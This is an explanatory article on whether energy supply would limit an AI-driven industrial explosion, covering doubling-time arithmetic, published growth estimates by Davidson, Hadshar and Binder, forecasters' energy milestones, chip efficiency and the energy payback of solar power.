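# Energy capture as a limit on an AI-driven economic explosion, and the conversion of planets into machinery and computers

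## Energy, power and the industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating growth in physical production that would begin once machines could build more machines without human labour. The idea comes from research on the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Today the size of the workforce limits production, because a factory owner can buy more machine tools but cannot manufacture more workers. If AI systems and robots could do all the work that people now do, an economy could use its output to build more robots, mines and factories, and its growth rate would depend on how fast this equipment could copy itself. Every copy would need energy, so energy capture, the conversion of sunlight, fuel or another source into usable power, might limit how fast the economy could grow. The same issue arises for industry on Earth, for industry in orbit, and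 for proposals to take whole planets apart to make solar collectors and computers.

Estimates of how fast such an economy could grow vary widely. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI industrial takeoff part 1* that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at most. Binder and several others who assume full automation estimate that the physical economy would double in about a year.

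### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which energy is used or supplied. Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A microwave oven uses about 1,000 watts, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*, so in an hour it uses about one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. National statistics usually give the energy used in a year. Dividing that figure by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives the average power, which is easy to compare with sunlight or the output of a power station.

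The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports that world energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 × 10^18 joules) in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 × 10^12 watts. The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports growth of 8 exajoules, or 1.3%, which implies a slightly larger total, close to 20 TW. Electricity is a small part of this. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that renewables generated 10,730 terawatt-hours, or 33.8% of all electricity, which implies a total of about 31,750 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.6 TW. Solar panels supplied about 0.3 TW of that.

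The 19 TW figure counts the energy in coal, oil and gas before burning, but counts solar and wind power as the electricity they produce. About two-thirds of primary energy escapes as heat before it does anything useful, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). That leaves roughly 6 TW of useful energy. A terawatt of solar electricity can therefore do more than a terawatt of coal, and an all-electric economy of today's size would need well under 19 TW.

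Sunlight is far larger than any of these flows. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives a standard value of 1,361 watts per square metre for sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth intercepts a disc of that light 6,378 km in radius, with an area of about 128 million square kilometres. This amounts to about 174,000 TW, some 9,000 times present energy use. Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, it is 340 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and air and clouds reflect or absorb part of it on the way down. The Sun's total output, 3.828 × 10^26 watts by the IAU value, is about 2.2 billion times what the Earth intercepts.

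### Counting doublings

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. Its doubling time T then stays fixed, and power use after a time t is

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T),

where P₀ is power use at the start. At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, so growth of 1.7% a year, the rate at which energy supply rose in 2025, means a doubling in about 41 years. Over a longer period the pace was somewhat quicker. The Energy Institute finds that energy demand rose sixfold in the last 75 years while the world economy grew fourteenfold, which works out at one doubling every 29 years for energy and every 20 years for the economy.

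The number of doublings between two levels of power is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. The table starts from 19 TW and uses three target levels. The first is 6,000 TW, roughly what solar power systems could deliver if they covered all of the Earth's land, based on the figures in Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026).

| Destination | Power (TW) | Doublings from 19 TW | Time at 20 years each | Time at 1 year each | Time at 2 weeks each |
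|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power from all land | 6,000 | 8.3 | 166 years | 8.3 years | 17 weeks |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 | 13.2 | 263 years | 13 years | 26 weeks |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 | 44.2 | 884 years | 44 years | 88 weeks |

The time needed to reach each destination depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting figure. Choosing between 18 TW and 20 TW changes each count by less than a fifth of a doubling, and starting from the 3.6 TW of electricity alone adds only 2.4 doublings. But the same growth takes about 520 times as long with a doubling time of twenty years as with one of two weeks. The last doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so an economy that doubled yearly and had covered half the land would be one year from covering the rest. The table assumes that each doubling time holds all the way to the destination.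 Growth could slow long before then, for instance because of the waste heat the Earth would have to radiate away at 6,000 TW of energy use.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how such growth might begin. They call the paper a "rough research note" and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect an intelligence explosion first, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, followed by slower physical growth. They argue that cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work because records of it are plentiful and a program doesn't have to deal with the frictions of the physical world. Developers can also run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, while millions of robots would take years to build.

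In their first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear phones or other sensors, and an AI system could watch what they do, advise them as they work and redesign the process around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about 10 times, by multiplying three factors: about 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who would move into manual jobs once AI had taken over their own. The multiplication is generous, because the best firms presumably owe part of their lead to better workers, and the estimate then counts that advantage twice. This stage ends because people can only work so efficiently and better advice does not increase the number of workers.

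The next stage is autonomous factories, in which robots and other machines replace human workers in every physical task, including making robots. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind a large set of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together the factories can reproduce the whole set, though no single robot needs to be able to copy itself. Growth now compounds because the added output includes more robot workers. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

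The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar think the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats suggest that complex replicators could double in days or weeks. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill keep the same order but call the last two phases "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing".

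The second and third stages are linked by an experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall by a fixed fraction each time production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar assume that halving the cost of making robots doubles the rate at which they multiply. From studies of other industries, they judge that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it doubles three times, a middle case, and the first doubling takes one year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The 8.3 doublings to 6,000 TW would then take about five years, instead of about eight at a constant growth rate.

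This pattern cannot continue for long, because the stages would add up to six years, at which point growth would become infinite. The Forethought note has the same problem. Its most aggressive extrapolation gives doubling times of under a second, so it uses the biological comparisons to keep the estimate plausible. The note also predicts that energy would limit the number of robots on Earth before raw materials did. If 5% of incoming sunlight powered robots that each drew 100 watts, about as much as a human body, the Earth could support 10^14 of them.

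### Two routes to a doubling in one year

Later calculations have most often used the estimate of the first doubling time, which assumes today's physical technology run by cheap, abundant AI. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways.

One way compares the value of a factory with the value of what it makes. If a factory worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new equipment each year, the stock of equipment can double in a year. US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the Forethought note prints billions, evidently a slip). Dividing capital by yearly value gives about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then make several corrections:

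- Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling a little.
- The ratio ignores the cost of human labour, very roughly half of the total, but automatic factories would also run day and night, and they expect the second effect to outweigh the first.
- Skilled AI management might raise productivity enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

This brings the estimated doubling times to a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the last correction, which is a judgement about machines that do not exist. The two dollar figures also cover only manufacturing and leave out the power stations, grids and mines that supply it. An industry that copied itself would have to copy those too, and if they need more capital than factories do for each dollar of yearly value, the true doubling time is longer.

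The other route is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock works three times as many hours, and if AI directs it as well as the best workers direct themselves, it does perhaps twice as much per hour. Its labour would then be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, within the current range of $30,000 to $150,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

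Davidson and Hadshar regard this as too simple. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because its owner spreads the building cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, owners would have to recover that cost in one year, and the charge would rise tenfold. Building factories faster would also cost more. A factory now takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building one in weeks. At a doubling time of about two years, these problems mostly disappear. Over two years the robot does $480,000 of work, enough to cover a fivefold rise in the factory charge. This raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, though replacing human designers and managers with cheap AI might halve it.

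Both routes thus give an answer of about a year, although Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the second. Its obvious weakness is that it uses today's wages. A robot earns $240,000 a year only while manual labour stays scarce, and a robot population that doubles every year would soon end that scarcity. The note is also not quite consistent about its result, which is "the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

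More detailed data give some support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This method does include power stations and mines. But it is only partly independent of Davidson and Hadshar's work, because they credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their first route. The yearly doubling also applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machines making machines and reinvests everything it produces. If it reinvested half its output, doubling would take 20 months. If growth starts from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in two more.

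Solar power is the closest thing to a real-world test. Ember finds that its output has been doubling about every three years, which shows that factories can expand a complicated energy technology quickly at large scale. But solar panels are still a small part of the energy system, and their makers draw steel, power and workers from an economy that grows much more slowly. If everything in the economy doubled at once, there would be no such outside supply.

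### Binding constraints

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy he describes takes a year to double. This is because robots and computer chips make up a small part of what the economy has to build, and most of the year goes into copying everything else. According to Binder, even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would have little effect on the growth rate.

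A binding constraint is the input whose scarcity sets the growth rate, so adding more of any other input changes little. Suppose an excavator takes 10 tonnes of steel and 50 megawatt-hours of electricity to make, and a region has 10,000 tonnes of steel and 25,000 megawatt-hours to spare each year. The steel is enough for 1,000 excavators but the electricity is enough for only 500, so the region makes 500. Doubling the steel supply would not change that, but doubling the electricity supply would raise output to 1,000. The region would then be using all its steel, so more electricity would not help without more steel.

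The same holds for growth over time. If steelworks could double every six months but power stations only every two years, excavator output would eventually double only every two years. In practice the proportions are less rigid, since manufacturers can switch materials or save power when either becomes expensive, and easing one constraint can soon expose another. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes one version of Binder's model in which making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. The doubling time falls only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

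Whether energy limits an industrial explosion depends largely on how much energy a new power system consumes before it produces any. Embodied energy is the energy used to make a product from raw materials. Energy payback time is how long a power system takes to deliver as much energy as was used to make it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days, which limits how fast such panels could supply the energy to make more panels.

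## The argument that energy use is the quantity that could grow fastest

Economists usually track growth through gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Some writers on AI think that energy use would be a better guide to an industrial explosion, because it could grow a thousandfold when population, consumption and GDP could not. They rarely set out the reasoning in full, but it runs roughly like this:

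1. The number of people cannot grow a thousandfold in a few years. Even at 2% a year, about the fastest that the world's population has ever grown, it would take some 350 years.
2. Each person's consumption cannot grow that much either, because people have limited time and limited appetites.
3. Measured GDP cannot do so, because it depends on what people buy and at what price, and AI would drive prices down.
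4. Machines and computers can multiply a thousandfold, if automatic factories make them without human labour.
5. Machines and computers run on energy.
6. Energy use is therefore the quantity that would reveal an industrial explosion, and the one that could grow fastest.

Few people would dispute that populations grow slowly or that machines need energy, but the claim about GDP is much weaker. The conclusion also depends on the unlisted assumption that the energy needed for a given amount of useful work will not fall much.

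### GDP and falling prices

The case against GDP comes up in *China is killing the US on energy*, Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview with Casey Handmer, a former NASA engineer whose company, Terraform Industries, makes synthetic natural gas from sunlight and air. Patel published that part of the conversation under the heading "GDP is broken, AGI's true value must be measured in total energy use". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can.) The proposal is Patel's, and Handmer does not object to it.

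Patel starts from a point he credits to James Bradbury and the essayist Gwern, that GDP could miss most of the value of what AI produces. If a data centre were full of AI systems that think as well as geniuses, GDP would include the money spent on its chips and electricity and the price of the text it sold, but both might be tiny next to the value of the work. If these systems replaced people on high salaries, GDP in money terms could even fall while the economy produced far more. Patel suggests that in the long run it might make more sense to measure an economy by "the raw energy use that we do rather than GDP".

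Handmer's own remarks are about prices. He compares AI with oil, which he thinks costs the world about $8 trillion a year. If people used a hundred times as much energy in the form of oil as in the form of food, and paid food prices for it, the bill would be $800 trillion. Yet nobody thinks cheap oil has made the economy poorer. His figures are loose. At $70 a barrel, the roughly 100 million barrels the world uses each day cost about $2.6 trillion a year. Petrol at $3 a US gallon is indeed about a hundred times cheaper per joule than a Big Mac, but only about three times cheaper than flour at $1 a kilogram. The comparison still shows that spending on a product can be a poor guide to how much an economy depends on it.

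Handmer expects AI to follow the same pattern. An AI system as good as a researcher paid $200,000 a year would in one sense be worth much more, because its owner could copy its output. But competition between AI companies would push its price down to a small multiple of its running cost. Handmer estimates that electricity makes up about a tenth of that cost. Earlier in the interview, he names chips as the main bottleneck for AI companies, ahead of solar power.

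Falling prices distort GDP. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on translation, and AI then cuts the price by 99% while the amount of translation rises tenfold, so spending drops to $10 billion. Statisticians correct for price changes, so real GDP still includes the extra translation, but they weight each product by its share of spending, and translation's share is now much smaller. A product that doubles in quantity every year but accounts for only 1% of spending adds about one percentage point to annual growth.

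This explains how GDP could leave out a large increase in cheap AI services, but not how it could leave out an industrial explosion, because GDP includes investment. Every new robot, factory and power station counts, even if no person ever consumes anything it makes. If the stock of machines doubled every year and machines kept their share of total spending, real GDP would eventually double about every year too, even if machines got cheaper. Measured GDP could then grow a thousandfold in about ten years, so the claim that it cannot is wrong for an industrial explosion, which is the case the argument is about.

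### A thousandfold rise as a milestone

Energy use has also served as a forecasting milestone. In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, moderated a written dialogue called *AI Timelines* between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI. Habryka asked them to forecast the year in which AI could do 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely in 2023, and the year in which "humanity or its descendants" would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023.

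Habryka chose these because they were fairly precise, though he granted that both were far from perfect measures of what worried people about AI. No one in the dialogue explains the number 1,000. One reader understood it as roughly the ratio of the sunlight reaching the Earth to present energy use, but that ratio is about 9,000. A thousandfold rise, to about 19,000 TW, would equal 11% of that sunlight and about three times what solar power systems could deliver from all of the Earth's land. To pass the milestone, a civilisation would therefore have to spread its collectors over the oceans or into space, or find some other very large source of energy, and no statistical quirk could produce such a rise.

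The median forecasts for when remote jobs would become automatable (the dates each person thought as likely to be too early as too late) were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Erdil's median for a thousandfold rise in energy use was 2177, past the end of the chart. Habryka published the other two energy forecasts only as curves on that chart. Another reader took Kokotajlo's curve to mean that the rise would come around 2031, about four years after remote jobs became automatable, and asked why it would take so long. Kokotajlo accepted that reading and replied that AI able to do every kind of job, including physical ones, might arrive in the same year as AI able to do remote work, but that actually replacing workers across the economy would take longer.

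The forecasters spent little of their three hours on energy. Erdil began by saying that he distrusts arguments with wild conclusions, and gave a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years as his main example. He could imagine compelling stories for and against it, and found it hard to judge how much weight to give either. Kokotajlo answered that building models and arguing over them is a better way to judge whether a conclusion is true than asking how wild it is. They then agreed to discuss remote jobs instead. Erdil's scepticism was mostly about timing. He thought it less likely than not that regulation, scarce capital and similar obstacles would prevent economic growth from eventually accelerating tenfold.

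All three have since revised their views, although mostly about software and jobs. About a year later, Cotra wrote in comments under the dialogue that her forecasts had become much shorter, because AI systems had improved at programming tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. She added that AI assistants were still of little use to her personally. Kokotajlo kept his median of 2027 for AGI. Erdil cut his median for remote work from 40 years to 30. He and Barnett explained in a 2025 podcast that this was mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he had predicted.

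In the more recent *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk, Cotra says that self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could keep themselves going without people, is more likely than not within ten years. Such systems would have to run their own mines, factories and power stations, so their arrival would be close to the starting point of an industrial explosion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, reported in early 2026 that his median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful for writing software that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. None of these revisions includes a new date for the thousandfold rise in energy use.

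Forecasting GDP milestones mixes a guess about when AI will arrive with a guess about what it will do to the economy. Matthew Barnett, Erdil's colleague and the more bullish of the two, expected economic growth above 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, but he was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as capable as a human at everything would push growth above 30%. Forecasts of energy use have the same drawback, since they depend on both when AI arrives and how fast people can build power stations.

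### The objection from past growth

One reader of the dialogue put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%. That rise would take ten doublings, or one every one to two years. According to historical estimates the reader collected, world energy use took about 90 years to double after 1800, then another 50 to double again by 1940. The fastest doubling took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, and the most recent took 40. A medium or large power station takes five to ten years to build even without legal delays. The reader doubted that AI could build any one station much faster, though it could build more at once.

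Other commenters added that software cannot do physical work, so people would have to build the first factories and then the tools for the next ones, while still needing food and sleep. One guessed that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, would still have taken about four years if its engineers had started with a complete design.

For energy use to grow a thousandfold by 2177, Erdil's median forecast, it would have to double every 15 years for a century and a half, faster than any doubling on record. At the average pace of the last 75 years, one doubling every 29 years, that growth would take until about 2310. So even Erdil's median implies a break from the historical pattern, though a later one.

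Commenters who replied conceded much of this. One agreed that an economy like today's could not grow a thousandfold in 20 years, but argued that an economy run by a million superintelligent AI systems would be different, and that neither a slow-growing workforce nor high consumption would hold back its growth. Another commenter, like Davidson and Hadshar, cited fruit flies, whose total mass can double every two days.

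Construction times are a more serious obstacle than the historical average, because they would still matter after full automation. If power stations take five years to build and capacity doubles every year, the stations under construction at any time must have 31 times the capacity of those already running. No economy could supply the steel and energy for that much construction from so small a base. With a building time of 18 months, which is how long Handmer says it takes to set up a new silicon refinery, the figure falls to 1.8. Yearly doublings are therefore plausible only for power sources that take about a year or less to build, which favours solar panels over large conventional power stations.

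Binder forecast that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in two. If it then doubled every year, the first ten doublings would take 14 years in total, within the period in which the sceptical reader considered such growth almost impossible. This calculation assumes that automation has already happened and that nothing else, such as the limit on how much heat the Earth can shed, slows growth. To put the probability below 0.1%, the reader would have to be nearly certain that one of these assumptions fails, and a record of energy systems built by people is not enough to justify that certainty.

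But the replies show only that fast growth is possible. When the others in the dialogue told Kokotajlo to allow for projects overrunning, he said that this applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, not to those made by extending a trend. For AI software, he could point to trends. For energy, extending the trend puts a thousandfold rise centuries away, and a forecast that it will happen within a decade or two relies entirely on imagined steps, in which robots build factories that build more robots. By Kokotajlo's own rule, that forecast should allow generously for delay.

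### Growth with less energy

GDP has grown faster than energy use over the past 75 years, which economists call decoupling. The Energy Institute's growth figures imply that each joule now supports about 2.3 times as much GDP as it did at the start of that period. GDP per joule rose by about 1.1% a year and energy use by about 2.4%, so roughly two-thirds of economic growth came with extra energy and one-third came from getting more out of each joule. Several rich countries have cut their energy use while their economies grew, though part of the cut came from heavy industry moving to other countries.

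GDP can grow without a rise in energy use. A better medicine may take no more energy to make than the one it replaces. An LED lamp gives the same light as a filament bulb using a fraction of the electricity. Lawyers, teachers and programmers can charge more for better work done in the same office. Most such gains are gradual, but AI might speed them up.

After Davidson published earlier work on explosive growth, a reader asked him whether AI could break the link between energy and the economy. He said he had not looked into it in depth but would expect large rises in both energy use and energy efficiency. Energy use might grow if solar panels spread across the world's deserts, an idea he took from the researcher Carl Shulman. Efficiency might grow because AI workers would need less energy than human ones, technology would improve faster, and new products such as virtual realities might use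 very little power. The saving on workers is probably smaller than it sounds, because a person who loses a job to AI still eats, travels and heats a home, so the economy saves only the energy used for the office and the commute.

Cheap energy can also make energy use grow faster than output. Handmer points out that engineers have spent decades making industrial processes efficient because energy was expensive. With very cheap solar power, they could choose processes that use twice as much energy but need less equipment and less time to build. If the goal were to copy the whole economy as fast as possible, they might well make that trade. This would support the claim that energy use could grow fastest, but it would make energy a worse measure of what the economy achieved, because a wasteful factory would count for more than an efficient one that made the same goods.

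### Computing per watt

Computing has become more efficient much faster than the economy as a whole. The amount of computing that a power supply can support is

computing per second = power × computing per joule,

so the growth rate of computing is the sum of the growth rates of the other two. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 could perform about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts. Its B200 chip of 2024 performs about 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts. That is 18 times as much computing, of which a factor of 5.4 came from efficiency and a factor of 3.3 from higher power. Computing per watt therefore rose by about 27% a year, doubling every 2.9 years. These are peak figures for the chips alone and leave out cooling and other equipment.

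Better software adds to this, since improved methods can get the same result with less computing. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil guessed that such improvements were worth about one doubling of computing a year. His estimate was for AI development in general, and the electricity saved on any given task could be quite different. Habryka considered one doubling a year "not very much" compared with everything else going on in AI. For energy supply, one doubling a year would be about forty times the current pace.

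The table compares these rates with the growth of energy supply. The last column assumes that each rate continues, though efficiency gains in particular may not.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply, 2025 | 1.7% | 41 years | about 410 years |
| Solar electricity, recent trend | 26% | 3 years | 30 years |
| Computing per watt, Nvidia chips, 2017–2024 | 27% | 2.9 years | 29 years |
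| Results per unit of computing, Erdil's guess | 100% | 1 year | 10 years |

At present, then, energy is far from the fastest-growing quantity. If chips and software kept improving at these rates, the results from each watt would grow a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. As long as efficiency improves at all, computing must grow faster than its energy use.

But greater efficiency does not necessarily keep energy use down. When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and if they buy more than twice as much each time the energy per task halves, total energy use rises. AI companies have been using more energy even as their chips improved, and are moving to data centres of several gigawatts. Patel thinks AI could need hundreds of gigawatts of extra power in the 2030s. Even an extra 500 gigawatts would be less than 3% of today's world energy supply, so total energy use would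 be a poor early warning of an explosion that began with software.

### Where efficiency runs out

The strongest support for using energy as a measure is that efficiency gains are finite. Computers that erase information must release a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. Energy supply has no comparable limit until it approaches the Sun's full output, and other stars could in principle provide more. Over a long enough period, continued growth in computing therefore has to come from more power.

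The human brain gives a rough idea of how much more efficient chips could become before then. Patel assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip does about as much computing as a brain, while using about 1,000 watts to the brain's 20. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that chips could become at least 50 times more efficient. Running a thousand AI systems for every person alive, each equal to one human mind, would take about 8,200 TW at the H100's efficiency, some 430 times present world energy use. At the brain's efficiency, it would take about 164 TW, less than nine times present use.

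Patel and Handmer make a similar estimate for land, but their result is ten times too high. Handmer supposes that 10 acres of solar panels could power a megawatt of chips, equal to 1,000 people, and concludes that one acre could support 1,000 people's worth of thought. Those assumptions give only 100. Patel then multiplies by 50 for brain-like efficiency and gets 50,000 minds per acre, which should be 5,000.

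A limited gain in efficiency matters less as computing grows. If efficiency can improve by at most a factor of 50, a thousandfold increase in computing needs only 20 times as much power, but a millionfold increase needs 20,000 times as much. The efficiency gain covers fewer than six doublings of computing. If chip efficiency improved by 27% a year, it would reach the limit in about 16 years. AI researchers might reach it much sooner, and after that computing could grow only as fast as its power supply.

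Heavy industry has less room to improve. Producing a tonne of iron from ore takes at least 6.6 gigajoules by any process, and steelworks that start from ore typically use about 20 gigajoules per tonne of steel. At best they could become about three times more efficient, so making a thousand times as much steel from ore would take more than 300 times as much energy. Recycling scrap takes less energy, but an economy that doubles its stock of machines every year has far too little scrap to build the next generation. An explosion in robots, factories and power stations would therefore need a large increase in energy almost from the beginning, whereas AI services could grow a great deal through better chips and software.

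## How fast today's power technology can reproduce itself

Energy payback time puts an upper limit on how fast a power supply can grow. Suppose a power system delivers P watts on average and has a payback time of T, so that adding a watt of capacity takes as much energy as one watt delivers in time T. If the owners spend all the output on new capacity, then

dP/dt = P/T,

and the power supply grows exponentially at a rate of 1/T. It cannot grow faster unless energy comes in from somewhere else. The shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 × T.

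The panel in the earlier example takes ten days to generate the 100 megajoules used to make it. A supply of such panels cannot grow faster than 0.1 per day, which means doubling every 6.9 days at best. The doubling time is shorter than ten days because growth compounds, with each new panel supplying energy to make more as soon as it is in place. A thousand panels together generate enough energy to make a new one every 14 minutes.

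A present-day solar farm with an energy payback time T of one year can grow at a rate of at most 1 a year, which means doubling every 8.3 months. If 4% of the panels fail each year, the limit falls only to 0.96. The share of output that goes into new panels matters far more. If the owner reinvests a fraction s of the energy, the farm can grow no faster than s/T, so reinvesting a quarter of it lengthens the minimum doubling time to 2.8 years.

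This limit counts only the energy used to make the panels. Building the factories that make them also took energy, and if each panel had to generate another 50 megajoules to cover its share of a factory, recovering the energy would take fifteen days instead of ten. A reader of Forethought's research note made a similar point, arguing that Davidson and Hadshar may have set the minimum doubling time of a solar-powered, self-copying factory much too low. The limit also depends on the panel's design. Today's panels contain a lot of material that helps them survive 25 years outdoors, and much lighter panels designed to last one year could recover their energy far sooner.

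### Two ways to count the payback

Life-cycle studies add up the energy that goes into a solar farm, from mining quartz to bolting down the frames, and divide it by the farm's yearly output. Researchers can count that output in two ways, and the results differ by a factor of two or three.

A farm that needs 10 gigajoules of energy to build each kilowatt of capacity, and yields 6 gigajoules of electricity per kilowatt each year, has an energy payback time of 20 months, counted in delivered electricity. Most life-cycle studies instead use the primary-energy convention, which credits the farm with the fuel a conventional power station would have burned to make the same electricity. A station that turns 40% of its fuel energy into electricity would burn 15 gigajoules of fuel to make those 6 gigajoules, so the payback time falls to 8 months.

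The primary-energy figure shows how soon a solar farm saves more fuel than its construction used. An economy that runs on its own solar panels has no fuel to save, so the delivered figure is the relevant one. But 20 months is too long, because published figures for embodied energy usually count the fuel burned to generate electricity rather than the electricity itself. If half of the 10 gigajoules was fuel burned in power stations, the factories received only 2 gigajoules of electricity from it. They therefore used 7 gigajoules in total, and the payback is 14 months.

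Studies that use the primary-energy convention mostly put the energy payback time of recent silicon solar farms between six months and a little over a year. Much of the spread comes from location, since a panel in northern Germany yields only about half as much as the same panel in Arizona. Binder counts delivered electricity instead and takes about a year as typical for large solar farms. A growth limit of roughly 1 per year is therefore a reasonable estimate for present technology, though it could be off by half in either direction.

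### Growth rates from input-output tables

Energy payback describes one product at a time. To estimate how fast a whole economy could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a set of industries can grow.

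An imaginary economy with two industries illustrates the calculation. Power stations make electricity from sunlight, and machine factories make all the equipment both industries use.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Electricity bought | Machine parts bought | Equipment owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | none | none | $4.00 |
| Machine factories | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.60 |

Suppose the factories make $100 of machines a year. They use up $30 of that as parts, which leaves $70 for new equipment. They also use $20 of electricity, which the power stations produce. The factories own $60 of equipment and the power stations own $80, a total of $140. Adding $70 a year to $140 gives a growth rate of 0.5 per year, or a doubling every 17 months. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, $14 of the new machines would replace it and the growth rate would drop to 0.4.

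The example also implies an energy payback time of 1.14 years, which is how long new generating capacity takes to produce the electricity used to make its equipment. An extra dollar of electricity a year requires $4 of equipment. To deliver that and supply their own parts, the factories have to make $5.71 of machines, which takes $1.14 of electricity. Growth therefore cannot exceed 0.875 a year. The actual rate is lower, at 0.5, because the factories need equipment too. Halving the equipment that power stations need would raise the rate to 0.7, compared with 0.64 for halving the equipment that factories need.

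With hundreds of industries the principle is the same. If x is a list of every industry's yearly output, the fastest balanced growth rate g satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where the table A gives each industry's purchases per dollar of output, D gives the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment and buildings it must own. A theorem about tables of non-negative numbers guarantees a single highest growth rate at which every industry can expand together. It also gives the size that each industry must have to reach that rate.

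### Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy

The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this calculation to 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. It assumes that all output goes back into production and that technology does not improve, apart from the AI and robots that replace workers. It then adds complications one at a time.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed day and night | Plants never stop |
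|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

All figures are growth rates per year. The middle column allows time for maintenance and tool changes, and the last column gives a theoretical maximum. Binder expects a robot economy to grow at a rate between the two. If none of its output were consumed, it would double every 9 to 14 months. The bottom row uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save, which gives doubling times of 1.2 to 2.2 years.

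The estimates depend more on the cost of robots and computers than Binder suggests in his shorter article. In the longer work, raising the cost of robot bodies and the amount of computing tenfold cuts the growth rate with day-and-night staffing from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, which lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

Delays reduce growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives a simple formula for an economy that would grow at a rate k without delays but must wait a time τ before new equipment can start work:

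g = k × e^(−gτ).

If k is 1 a year, a six-month delay reduces growth to 0.70 a year, and a two-year delay reduces it to 0.43. Long delays also make other improvements less useful. With a two-year delay, equipment ten times as productive raises growth only to 1.1. The first part of the series assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders add materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Most large factories now take one or two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

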